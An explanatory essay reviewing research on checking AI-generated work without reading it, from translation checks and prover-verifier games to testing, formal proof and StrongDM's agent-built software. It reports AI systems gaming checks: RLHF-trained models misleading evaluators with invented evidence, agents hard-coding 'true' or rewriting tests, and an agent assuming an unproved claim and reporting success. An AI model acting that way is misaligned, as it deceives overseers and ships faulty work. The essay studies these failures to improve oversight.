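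The drawback is that a label holds much less information than a summary. She might learn from it which articles to handle carefully, but not whether a warning has survived the rewrite. The study is also small, and it mainly shows how people work with such a tool, not how many errors remain in their finished pipelines. But it suggests that people often can't write the full specification before they check the output, because they discover part of what they want by looking at results.

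### Relying on a translation you can't read

Translation is the extreme case. If the firm publishes its articles in Chinese and the editor reads only English, she can't compare the versions herself, however much time she has. In hospitals and other places where errors can hurt someone, people already decide whether to rely on translations they can't check.

She has two common ways to check a translation without reading it. A quality estimate is a score from an automated system that predicts how good the translation is without a correct one for comparison. Back-translation turns the Chinese text into English again so that she can compare it with the original. If the English that comes back is wrong, the fault may lie in either translation. Laban and colleagues borrowed the idea of back-translation for their round trips, which have the same weakness.

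Back-translation can also hide an error. The English word "light" can mean a lamp or the opposite of heavy. If the first system picks the wrong meaning, the second may still translate the result back as "light", and the editor won't see the mistake. A missing "not" will usually show up, though. If the translation of "Do not switch the router off" drops the "not", the back-translation is likely to give the same dangerous instruction, "Switch the router off".

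In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods by having physicians decide whether to give patients machine-translated discharge instructions from an emergency department. Quality estimates made the physicians better at relying on good translations and rejecting bad ones. But back-translation helped them detect more of the errors that could have harmed a patient, many of which the estimates missed.

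This makes sense if a quality estimate judges the text as a whole and a physician knows which sentence matters. A discharge letter may be translated very well except for one wrong dose. Physicians can use their medical knowledge to check a back-translation, whereas relying on a score means trusting another system.

*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) tested four kinds of help on people who couldn't read the translation and had to decide whether to share it. Highlighting possible errors didn't significantly improve their decisions. Explanations from a language model, back-translations, and question-and-answer tables did. The tables helped most, by letting people compare answers based on the original with answers to the same questions based on the translation.

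The editor could use such a table even for her English articles. For example, the answer to "May I switch the router off while the light is flashing?" should be "no" in both the old article and the new one. If it is "yes" in the new one, she has found a reversed warning without reading either article in full. But a person or a system has to think of the question, and the table gives no information about sentences that no question covers.

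## Can generated work be made easier to understand?

Question-and-answer tables helped people judge a translation without learning the language, and researchers have looked for similar help with other generated work. Some train the model to write output that people can check, and others change how the screen displays the work. The simplest option is to ask an AI to explain the work. All of these approaches aim to improve legibility, which is how easily a person can follow generated work and tell whether it is right. Work can be easy to follow but hard to judge, as with the reversed warnings in the 1,200 help articles.

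### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained OpenAI models on grade-school math problems. When they rewarded only correct final answers, the model solved more problems, but its solutions got longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. OpenAI reported that these judges made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

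Kirchner and colleagues tried to prevent this with a prover-verifier game, in which a large model (the prover) writes solutions and a small one (the verifier) judges them. Each round works as follows:

1. The researchers train the verifier on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, so that it learns to score the correct ones higher. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power behind it.
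2. They give the prover other problems and assign it one of two roles. In the helpful role it should solve the problem correctly, and in the sneaky role it should write a wrong solution with a subtle flaw.
3. A program compares each final answer with the known one, and the verifier scores how convincing the solution is. The prover earns a reward for being convincing and right in the helpful role, or convincing and wrong in the sneaky role.
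4. The new solutions go into the mixture for training the next verifier, and the next round begins.

The prover's reward depends on *s*, a solution's score minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. If *s* is above zero, the reward is *s* when the answer fits the prover's role and −*s* when it doesn't. Otherwise, the reward is −1. For example, a correct solution that scores 0.6 above average gets a reward of 0.6 in the helpful role and −0.6 in the sneaky role.

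The sneaky role exposes the verifier to the kinds of error it would otherwise miss. In the ideal case, which real models only approximate, the helpful prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions. Kirchner and colleagues call this completeness. The verifier also rejects every wrong solution that a similar prover could write, which they call soundness.

Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to mislead the verifier, and the flaws in its solutions became subtler. The helpful prover solved more problems, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately, based on almost 16,000 judgments by 75 people. By the end, the helpful prover was correct more often than the original model, which had learned from human-written math, and its solutions were about as easy to judge.

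Kirchner and colleagues also report that people got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, but the evidence is weak. It comes from a pilot in which 10 people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected their answers. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed.

Solutions written for a small model were also easier for people, which is surprising because nothing in the training measured human understanding. But the result depended on the verifier's size. With a verifier ten times smaller, the prover produced repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to mislead, and the solutions were hard to read.

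### The price of legibility

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60% accuracy for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model, which is a large loss in exchange for clearer working.

Part of the trouble may be that the prover had to find the answer and justify it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite its working so people could check it, and Kim and Lee built a version of this. Their solver only has to produce correct answers. A translator then rewrites the solution, keeping the solver's answer, and plays the game against a verifier.

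The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9%, so the tax almost disappeared. Kim and Lee's own version of the original game reached only 22.3%. They acknowledge that their prover had no space to reason before writing its proof, which may explain some of that gap. They also used small, old models. They say the translated solutions were generally shorter and more structured, but they didn't test whether people found them easier to check.

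Neither version of the game would help much with the router articles yet. The training needs problems with known answers, and "plainer language" has none. Kirchner and colleagues also point out that some judgments are hard to justify in words. Most people can recognize a friend's face but can't write out the steps that prove who it is, and recognizing a friendlier sentence may be similar. The new articles are also already easy to read, and what the editor needs is a legible account of how they differ from the old ones.

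### Accepting edits one at a time

When a chatbot returns a complete new draft, the author has to work out what changed. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 64 US office workers, in which 86% said they merged a chatbot's suggestions into their document by hand and 17% said they copied the new version as it was. Laban built an editor called InkSync to make a chatbot's changes visible.

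In InkSync, the model must return each change as the exact old words, the new words and a flag for whether the change adds information. The program discards the change if the old words don't occur in the draft. Otherwise it marks the change in place, with inserted and deleted words in different colors, and the writer accepts or dismisses it. If the model has flagged new information, the writer gets a warning and suggested web searches for checking it. An audit view later marks all the generated text still in the document so a second person can check it.

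The team's first study, in which people edited emails with several versions of the tool, showed the need for this. Of 200 edited documents, 28% contained minor factual errors and 12% contained major ones. In a second study, people accepted 44% fewer inaccurate edits with the checking procedure, and the audit helped identify up to 73% of inaccurate edits. The models were from 2023 and the task was customizing a sales email, so these figures are a poor guide to how many errors would get through today, but comparing two whole drafts is still the same problem.

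A display of single edits would show the paragraphs lost from the router articles as struck-out text, including the repair line's number. It would also show a lost "not" as one struck-out word if the model changed only a few words around it. In a full rewrite, the "not" would be one of many deletions.

The warnings about new information would help less. Deleting a paragraph adds no information to flag. Reversing a safety warning arguably does, but the model that dropped the "not" by mistake would have to detect its own error. The audit view marks only text that is present, so it can't show a missing paragraph, and it would mark the reversed warning along with almost every other sentence.

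Accepting edits one at a time makes sense for an email or a contract, but it works poorly for a large collection. If each article had 15 edits, the editor would face 18,000 decisions, which would take her 25 hours at five seconds each. Anthropic's testers were already blocking fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts.

### A map of the project

A diff or a list of edits shows what changed, but not what else depends on it. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) tried to show programmers these dependencies by adding a graph beside the usual chat with a coding agent. Each box in the graph stands for something the software does, such as tracking a budget, and labeled arrows show how the boxes work together. Users can open a box for more detail or click on it to request a change. Boxes blink while the agent reads or edits the corresponding files, and changed boxes stay highlighted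 afterwards.

A separate model writes the graph and is instructed to use no more than eight boxes. This limit keeps the overview readable but leaves out more of a large project than of a small one. The graph is also generated, so its descriptions may be wrong.

Chou and colleagues randomly assigned 16 developers to work with or without the graph. Everyone used the same agent to make three changes to a text-processing program, each building on the one before. They then answered questions about what they had built, with access to the project but not the agent.

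| Chou and colleagues | With graph | Without graph |
|---|---|---|
| Median score on the features they built (out of 16) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Group's points for relationships between parts | 37 | 27 |
| Group's points for exact locations in the code | 7 | 17 |
| Median extra time on later tasks, compared with the first | 0.4 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Median trust in the agent (4 to 20) | 17 | 18 |

The graph seems to have changed what people understood more than how much they understood. That could still be useful, since a programmer can search for a function but may have to read several files to find out how it affects the rest of the code. The steadier pace is the clearest difference, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. With only eight people in each group, any of these differences could change in a larger study. An AI model scored the answers, with no independent human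 scorer.

The low scores in both groups may matter more than the differences between them. Every program passed all its tests, yet each group earned only 44 of a possible 128 points for understanding the features it had just built. Participants could easily complete the tasks without this understanding by pasting the instructions into the agent and waiting for the tests to pass. All eight people with the graph admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them.

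They mostly used the graph to see how the project fitted together and where the agent was working. They made 43 of their 47 requests to the agent through the chat. Some wanted diffs and independent tests before relying on the result, which seems sensible, because the graph showed where a change was but not whether it was right.

A graph of the editor's pipeline would probably have boxes for removing the notice, rewriting the article, changing the product name and saving the file. If she opened the first box and read "keeps only the text before the notice", she might remember the repair line, but she would learn nothing new from "removes the outdated notice". The graph wouldn't show the lost "not", because it isn't part of the pipeline's structure.

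### Results from the middle of the run

The editor would learn more from seeing what each step did to her own files. If she stops the pipeline after the stripping step, a program could group identical deletions so that she doesn't have to read all 1,200. The ordinary notice would fall into one group, leaving the 40 longer deletions separate, and she could look through those in a few minutes.

This works because the stripping step should remove the same text every time, so exceptions stand out. The model step is supposed to change every article differently. The most useful display for that step might be a list of each old warning next to the new one, but something has to find the warnings first.

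Short explanations attached to the relevant parts of the work might also help. Ivie, a system that Chou and colleagues mention, attaches explanations at different levels of detail to generated code. For the stripping line, an explanation could show an article with a notice and a phone number below it going in, and the same article coming out with both removed. This would expose the fault. An example in which the notice came last would hide it, so the editor should ask to see an unusual article as well as a typical one.

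Highlighting parts of generated work doesn't always help. Chou and colleagues cite a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which programmers worked faster and made more targeted edits when the tool highlighted the code they would probably need to change. Highlighting the code to which the model had assigned a lower probability didn't have this effect. This second kind of highlighting can also miss mistakes, because a model can assign a high probability to code that is wrong.

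| What the editor sees | The 40 lost paragraphs | The 6 lost "nots" |
|---|---|---|
| Single edits, as in InkSync | Visible as struck-out text | Visible, but easy to miss in a full rewrite |
| Warnings about new information | Not visible | Visible only if the model flags its own mistake |
| Audit view of generated text | Not visible | Marked, along with almost everything else |
| Graph, as in Vibe-GUIDE | At most a hint, if a box states the rule | Not visible |
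| Grouped deletions after the stripping step | Visible as exceptions | Not visible |
| Worked example | Visible if the example has text below the notice | Visible only in an example from an affected article |

### Asking an AI to explain it

Asking for an explanation takes less preparation than any of this. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this kind of help makes code easier to understand.

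Twenty computer science students read six Java programs of about 30, 45 or 70 lines. For half of the programs, they could ask Google's Gemini anything while reading. They then answered four questions about each program without Gemini, though they could still see the code.

To measure how hard the students were working, the researchers attached a small vibrating motor to each student's arm or shoulder. It buzzed every three to five seconds, and the student pressed a button in response. People usually react more slowly when their main task takes up more of their attention. The students also rated their workload after each program, which provides a measure of perceived effort to compare with their reaction times.

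With the AI, students' reaction times were 11.2% slower overall. They were 12.7% slower during reading and still 6.9% slower during the questions, when the AI was no longer available. The researchers excluded moments when students were typing, so typing doesn't explain the slowdown. Despite the paper's title, the work took more attention with the AI and didn't feel easier, since students' ratings of workload and difficulty showed no significant difference.

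The extra attention didn't produce better answers. The average score was 3.22 out of 4 with the AI and 3.23 without it. These scores don't rule out a benefit, because the questions were so easy that students got full marks on about half of the programs. Students also had to spend a minimum time on each program, so the experiment couldn't show whether explanations save much time. The results also don't show how students would have done with a difficult program or one that contained a fault.

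The extra load may have come from having to work with the AI rather than from the explanation itself. Students had to divide their attention between two screens, think of questions and decide whether to believe the replies. Many got an overview from the AI and checked it against the code, which is a sound approach but means doing two things at once. About a quarter read the explanation instead of the code. One of them said the AI's long replies took longer to read and made them miss vital information.

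For people who can read the code, then, an explanation adds to what they have to read. The editor can't read the line of code that does the stripping, so she would gain more from a correct explanation. But if it is wrong, she can't check it against the code, as the students could.

### Explanations that persuade without informing

The main objection to relying on explanations is that an explanation can be convincing without being good. Language models often learn from human approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the main model learns to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If people tend to approve of a certain kind of wrong answer, the training also rewards the model for producing it.

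*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two kinds of task. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

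The training made people approve more answers but barely increased the number of correct ones. The table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Wen and colleagues: share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, feedback specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general chatbot feedback | 46.7% | 70.2% |
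| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the training, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers to the reading questions, which is worse than a coin flip, even though they had the passage in front of them. They used all their time on the reading questions and spent slightly longer than before on the programs, so they weren't being lazier.

The trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics or quotations taken out of context, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. Its wrong programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator had written but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program.

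Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train on, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. This matched what evaluators tended to check, but it wasn't direct human approval. The models were also small and are now old, so these percentages aren't reliable estimates for current agents. The mechanism is more likely to still apply, because it requires only that people reward some wrong answers. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model's wrong answers misled people much less often.

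This fits well with Kirchner's results, in which people couldn't follow solutions from models rewarded only for correct answers and believed wrong answers from models rewarded only for approval. The prover-verifier game rewards the helpful prover for being convincing only when its answer is also correct.

Later studies of explanations have more encouraging results, though they test different things. In the 2025 experiment by Ki and colleagues, explanations from a language model improved people's decisions about translations they couldn't read. In White and colleagues' study, students said they checked explanations of complicated code against their own reading but tended to accept explanations of simple code. That habit can turn into automation bias, and it would be risky with the editor's pipeline, where the most serious fault in the program was in a single simple line. In the Vibe-GUIDE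 study, people who could see more of the project trusted the agent slightly less, so extra information doesn't always increase trust.

### Explanations that people can check

Kirchner's idea of soundness suggests asking whether an explanation would look just as good if the work were wrong. "I removed the outdated notices and kept all the facts" would look the same whether or not the pipeline had worked, so the editor can only decide whether to believe it. A list of everything the stripping step deleted would look different after a faulty run, because it would include phone numbers that should have been kept.

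A reader can therefore check an explanation only if it refers to something outside itself that the reader can examine. A programmer can check the explanation "The program keeps only the text before the word 'Notice:'" by reading the line of code. The editor can check it if she can try the step on an article that has text below the notice.

Citing evidence isn't enough if nobody checks it. Wen's evaluators could have searched the passage to see whether a quotation was invented, but they had three minutes and about 5,000 tokens of text. A link to the exact sentence would have made that check quick. It would have helped less with a real quotation taken out of context, because the reader would still have to decide whether the quotation supported the answer.

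It also matters who chose the evidence. If the model picks five warnings to show that its rewrite is safe, the editor can check those five and learn nothing about the others. She would do better to choose the articles herself, or have a code step list every deletion, so that the model can't accidentally leave out the ones that show a problem.

An explanation she can't fully check may still help her decide where to look. If a model's explanation includes a warning that the stripping step could remove text below the notice, she can open an article where she remembers a paragraph below the notice and see whether it is still there. She can do this without trusting the model's account of the code.

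## Can testing what a pipeline does replace reading it?

Opening an article to see whether a paragraph is still there is a small test. It takes no knowledge of the code, and a program could do the same for all 1,200 help articles. Whether such checks can replace reading the code depends on how much they cover and who decides what to check.

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) compares checks by their coverage. Tests cover a limited number of inputs. A check built into the program runs every time the program does, so it can catch a fault as it happens. A proof covers every possible input. All three need a statement of what should be true, and Lahiri's main concern is that only the user can confirm that this statement is right.

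### Example tests

An example test checks a single case. A test of the stripping step might use an article that ends with the old notice. The faulty line passes this test and would pass every similar test. It fails only on an article with text below the notice.

To write good examples, a person has to know the unusual cases and the right result for each. The editor knows both, but she may not think of the repair line when making up examples. The agent is unlikely to help, because if it assumed that the notice always comes last, it will probably write test articles with the notice at the end.

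Another approach is to let a program choose the examples and ask the person only to judge them. TiCoder, a research tool from Microsoft, does this in four steps:

1. A language model writes several candidate programs for the user's request, and several tests.
2. The tool runs every test on every candidate.
3. It shows the user the test that divides the candidates most evenly, and asks whether the expected output is right.
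4. It discards the candidates that disagree with the answer, and may then ask about another test.

A test splits the candidates into two groups, and its score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger one. With six candidates, a three-three split scores 1 and a five-one split scores 0.2. The even split is better because it removes half the candidates whatever the user answers.

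Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, asked 15 programmers to find the one correct program among five suggestions. The programmers succeeded 40% of the time without tests and 84% of the time when they first judged two tests as right or wrong. When they had to supply the expected output themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement over having no tests. Part of the gain came from having fewer programs left to read. The tasks were single short functions, and the percentages are out of date because the model was GPT-3.5.

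One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0, but half of the participants who had to supply the answer said 3. Everyone who was instead shown 0 as the proposed answer accepted it. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might have accepted a wrong answer too, although participants did reject the wrong answers they saw in another task. These errors matter because they make the tool discard the correct program.

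The editor could use the same idea to choose between independently written versions of the stripping step. If one version kept the repair line's number and another deleted it, she would know at once which was right. But if all of them cut everything below the notice, she would see no difference that prompted her to check.

### Properties that must always hold

A property is a statement about an input and its output that should be true for every valid input. In property-based testing, a program generates many inputs and checks the property on each. Nobody has to work out the correct output for each input, so it is practical to check thousands.

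The difficulty is choosing properties that are strong enough. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that sorts a list of numbers. A test might check that the output is in order, but a program that drops half the numbers would pass. The test also has to check that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

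The obvious property for the stripping step, "No article contains the old notice," has the same weakness. It is true of all 40 shortened articles, and it would be true of 1,200 blank pages. Expert reviewers missed this weakness in a specification Lahiri describes for finding the elements that two lists share. They had rated it strong, but it required only that every element of the result be in both lists, with no repeats, so an empty result always satisfies it.

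A better property to test is that the stripping step removes the notice and nothing else. If the notice has the same wording everywhere, a program can check this exactly by putting the notice back and comparing the result with the original. It would flag all 40 shortened articles within seconds, and the editor would only have to understand the property being tested.

For the model step, she wants to check that no article loses a paragraph and that every warning keeps its negation. Both are harder to check. A rewrite in plainer language may legitimately merge two paragraphs, so a missing paragraph isn't always an error. For the warnings, a program could look for "not" or "never" in each old version and flag the new one if the word is gone. This would catch the 6 reversed warnings, but it would also flag "Leave the router on while the light is flashing", which is a good rewrite. It would miss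 "Switch the router off while the light is flashing, not afterwards", because that sentence still contains "not". The editor would have to read the flagged sentences and remember that a warning can pass the check with its meaning reversed.

AI systems can now propose useful properties themselves. In Naziri and colleagues' study, an agent wrote property-based tests for ten large programs, including databases and compilers. The researchers filed 180 bug reports from these tests, but 44 duplicated other people's reports. Of the remaining 136, maintainers had confirmed 65, rejected 3, and not yet responded to the rest. Finding 65 new bugs is impressive because these are mature programs that many people had already tested.

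But 78% of the agent's tests checked a property taken from the program's documentation. The editor's pipeline has no documentation except her own loosely worded request. Somebody also has to recognize false alarms. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), which introduced this agent, describes the alarms as mostly reliable, but according to Naziri and colleagues, the paper classified only 28 of 50 sampled alarms as real bugs.

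### Comparisons between related inputs

A person who doesn't know the right output may still know how two outputs should be related. Someone who can't work out the square of 417 can know that the square of −417 must be the same number. Tests based on such relations are called metamorphic tests, and three computer scientists proposed them in 1998 (Terragni, 2026, *From Untestable to Testable*). The round trips that Laban and colleagues used to measure damage to documents rely on a similar idea.

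One such test would suit the stripping step well. The editor takes any article, adds the line "Thank you for reading" at the end, and runs the step on both versions. The outputs should differ only by the added line, but the faulty step deletes it because it comes after the notice. She would discover the fault on the first article she tried, even if she had forgotten that 40 of them continue below the notice. Adding the line at the top would not reveal the fault, so she still has to think about which changes might cause trouble.

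For the model step, she could reverse a warning in the original and check that the rewrite reverses too. If both rewrites give the same instruction, one of them must be wrong. However, the model's output varies between runs. A hundred such comparisons would give her a rough idea of how often the model loses a negation, but they wouldn't show that the particular articles she is about to publish are free of that error.

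In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), Terragni's group tested three language models with 36 relations and about 560,000 comparisons. The models violated the expected relation in 18% of cases on average, with rates from 0% to 80% depending on the relation. The models are old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. False alarms are a more lasting problem. When the researchers examined 937 violations by hand, only about 62% were real faults. In many of the others, a small change to the input had altered its meaning, or two different outputs were both acceptable. A person who knows the subject has to judge which violations are real faults.

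### Formal proof

A formal proof shows by logic that a program meets its specification for every input. The specification has to be written in a mathematical language. A program called a verifier checks the proof, so nobody needs to read it, however long it is.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) is the best recent example. Two MIT researchers used AI agents to prove that xv6, a small operating system kernel (the core program that controls the hardware and runs everything else), behaves correctly. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long and took 102 days. While working on it, they found 11 bugs in the kernel, some of which would have crashed it.

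Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to understand the theorem, though they didn't have to inspect its proof. Under the theorem, for example, if a user types a command to print "hello world", the computer may print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The theorem doesn't require the computer to print anything, so a machine that never responded would satisfy it. They acknowledge this, and they ran the system to confirm that it does respond. They were also heavily involved in designing the proof, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

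Agents have become much better at proving programs correct when somebody gives them the specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) found that models could produce a verified program for 82% of specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, but for only 27% in Lean, where proofs take more work. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) set agents the harder task of building whole projects in Lean, and the best agent fully solved 27 of 43. A formal audit found errors in some of the specifications after they had passed manual review.

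A verifier can therefore accept a program without checking that its result is correct. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier research pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7, and the verifier accepted 99.1% of its programs for one set of simple tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, which is a statement of what must be true of the result. Only 1.9% had one that referred to a named part of the specification. The verifier had mostly established that the programs were well formed and would finish. The researchers blame the way people report such results, since the earlier pipeline hadn't asked for postconditions. In their own pipeline, where every accepted program had to refer to the specification, 11% to 15% still failed hidden tests.

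### The gap between the specification and the intention

If the specification is the weak point, an AI could write that too. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 500 real problems from software projects. Without any specification, Claude Opus 4.8 produced repairs that passed the hidden tests for 85.0% of the problems. AI auditors then looked for inputs on which each repair behaved differently from the known correct one. Excluding the repairs where they found such a difference lowered the figure to 58.2%. By this measure, almost a third of the repairs that had passed the tests were wrong, although some of the differences may concern cases that the problem report left open.

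The model still solved about 85% of the tasks when it wrote its own specification and proved its repair against that specification. It solved about 95% when given a correct specification. Some of that gain came from the correct specifications showing which functions to change, and the researchers had built them with access to the solution, which an operator wouldn't have.

The AI auditors passed only 56% of the specifications that the model wrote by itself. Most of those that failed covered only part of the required behavior. For example, "remove the notice" is incomplete without "and nothing else".

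*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives an example of such an omission. Philipp had agents write security software and prove properties of it, and the verifier accepted all 49,280 proof obligations (small claims for it to check). However, in the code that sets up encrypted connections, the agent had swapped two fields in the formula for the keys. No obligation covered the order of those fields, and the first encrypted message failed when the software tried to communicate with OpenSSH, a widely used program that other people had written. For most modules, "proven" meant only that the program wouldn't fail in certain ways while running, such as by reading outside its memory.

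Philipp concludes that a human's main remaining duty is to compare the specification with the standard it is supposed to express. People may be worse at this than they think. *STL* (2023) found that people struggled to judge whether specifications in one kind of formal logic ruled out unwanted behavior, and that experts overestimated how readable such specifications are. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by studying how well people understand generated postconditions in Python.

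For the stripping step, the editor could get around this by stating the rule in English and trying it on a few odd articles. A programmer might prove the step correct, but a proof would be excessive for 1,200 files because a program can check every one. The model step can't be proved correct because it has no exact specification.

### Checking a sample

The editor can read some of the finished articles to look for faults that no program can reliably detect. Factories do something similar in acceptance sampling, where an inspector examines a random sample from a batch and accepts the batch if the sample has few enough faults.

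Suppose she reads 60 of the 1,200 articles, chosen at random. The probability that the first is not one of the 40 shortened articles is 1,160/1,200. If it isn't, the probability that the second isn't either is 1,159/1,199, and so on. Multiplying all 60 fractions gives about a 0.12 probability that she sees no shortened articles, so there is an 88% chance that she sees at least one. The same calculation gives only a 27% chance that she sees at least one of the 6 reversed warnings.

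She also has to notice the fault. If she has a 50% chance of noticing each reversed warning she reads, her chance of catching at least one of the 6 falls to about 14%.

Finding no faults in a random sample of 60 of the 1,200 articles lets her say, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 5% of all the articles are faulty. If 57 of them were faulty, a sample of that size would still contain none of the faulty ones about 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately the same limit. If she notices only half of the faults she reads, the limit is nearly 10%.

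A larger sample would help, but she would have to read about 470 articles to have a 95% chance of including even one reversed warning. At three minutes each, that would take more than 23 hours.

She would do much better to choose which articles to check. Suppose 150 of the original articles contain a warning with "not" or "never", including the 6 whose warnings the model reversed. A program can find those 150 by searching the originals, where the word is still present.

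| What the editor checks | Chance of catching a shortened article | Chance of catching a reversed warning |
|---|---|---|
| 60 random articles, if she notices every fault | 88% | 27% |
| 60 random articles, if she notices half | 64% | 14% |
| 60 of the 150 articles with a "not" or "never" warning, if she notices every fault | Not meant for this | 96% |
| 60 of those 150, if she notices half | Not meant for this | 74% |
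| A program that checks what the stripping step removed from all 1,200 | 100% | 0% |

She could also skip the rest of each article and compare all 150 old warnings with their new versions. At 20 seconds a pair, this would take 50 minutes. Even if she had only a 50% chance of noticing each reversed warning, she would have a 98% chance of finding at least one. Finding one would be enough to make her check the others more carefully.

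This works only because she knows that a model can drop a negation and that a reversed warning is dangerous. Reading a random sample of articles is less likely to catch these faults, but it can reveal kinds she hasn't thought of, so it is worth doing as well.

### StrongDM's software factory

The software company StrongDM has gone further than almost anyone in replacing reading with testing. Its chief technology officer describes the approach in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026). In July 2025, he and two colleagues formed a team with the rule that humans must not write code, and they then added a rule that humans must not review it. People write specifications and describe how the software should behave, and agents do the rest.

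The team began with ordinary tests, but the agents soon found shortcuts, such as writing a program that always returns "true" to pass any test that expects "true". An agent could also rewrite a test to match its code. The team therefore moved to what it calls scenarios, descriptions of a user doing something from start to finish. It often stores these outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't see them.

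StrongDM's software manages people's access to other companies' services. The agents couldn't run thousands of experiments on the real services, so they built working imitations of Okta, Jira, Slack and three Google products, which the company calls a Digital Twin Universe. The software can then run through thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in a live service. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, explains that the agents built the imitations from the services' public documentation. The team also required the imitations to work with the popular client libraries, the programs other developers use to connect to the real services.

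Some of StrongDM's products contain language models, so the same scenario can go differently each time. The team therefore measures "satisfaction" rather than a simple pass or fail. Satisfaction is the share of all observed runs that, by a language model's assessment, would probably satisfy the user.

McCarthy presents the factory as a success, but his account gives no satisfaction scores and no figures for defects, outages, security problems or customers. Willison saw working demonstrations in October 2025, when the team was three months old. The company has also published some of the software, including a storage system with about 32,000 lines of code. This is good evidence that three people can produce a lot of working software this way. It doesn't show how often the software fails, or whether it would fail less if somebody read the code.

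The approach is also expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI use has room for improvement. Willison says he finds the methods much less interesting at around $20,000 a month per engineer.

### When the same model writes the code and the tests

If an agent misunderstands a request, it may put the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests, and the tests will pass. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* makes this objection to StrongDM. People who test someone else's work bring different assumptions and make different mistakes, but that difference is much smaller when one model writes both the code and the tests. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) investigates a related danger, that a model given both a requirement and a faulty program may write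 a specification that matches the program instead of the requirement.

Keeping the test scenarios secret stops an agent from writing code to fit them, but two agents can still misread the same sentence in the same way without seeing each other's work. An imitation of Slack could also contain the same mistake about Slack as the software being tested on it.

A better reply is to include something in the checks that the model didn't make. Philipp's agents had written their own tests, but OpenSSH, which other people wrote, exposed the swapped fields. StrongDM's client libraries provide a similar check on its imitations. A verifier is useful for the same reason, since it applies fixed rules and a bad proof won't pass just because it sounds convincing. The editor has her 1,200 original articles, and a test that uses them will include the 40 with text below the notice, whether or not the agent accounted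 for them.

Agents can still find ways around a strict check. When one of Philipp's agents couldn't prove something, it told the verifier to assume it and reported success. After he forbade this, the agent excluded many parts of the code from the proof. He couldn't ban such exclusions outright because they are sometimes necessary. He caught both problems by reviewing the work, so he had to understand what the checks covered even though he never wrote the code.

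### When the specification leaves out what mattered

Testing won't reveal a problem that nobody thought to test for. If the editor checks only for lost paragraphs and missing negations, she won't notice that the model has changed "wait ten minutes" to "wait two minutes".

Defenders of testing can fairly answer that reading has the same problem, since a programmer who didn't know the articles would probably approve the stripping line. A specification is also usually much shorter than the program, so people have more time to think about each sentence.

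The checks can be tested too. Lahiri describes measuring a specification by altering correct outputs and counting how many of the wrong versions it rejects. The editor can do this by hand with one good article. She deletes a paragraph, removes a "not", changes a ten-minute wait to two minutes and swaps the product name for a competitor's, then runs her checks. If they accept the article with the wrong waiting time, she knows she needs a check on numbers. She doesn't have to read any code, but she does have to imagine how an article could go wrong, and her knowledge of customers and routers helps with that.

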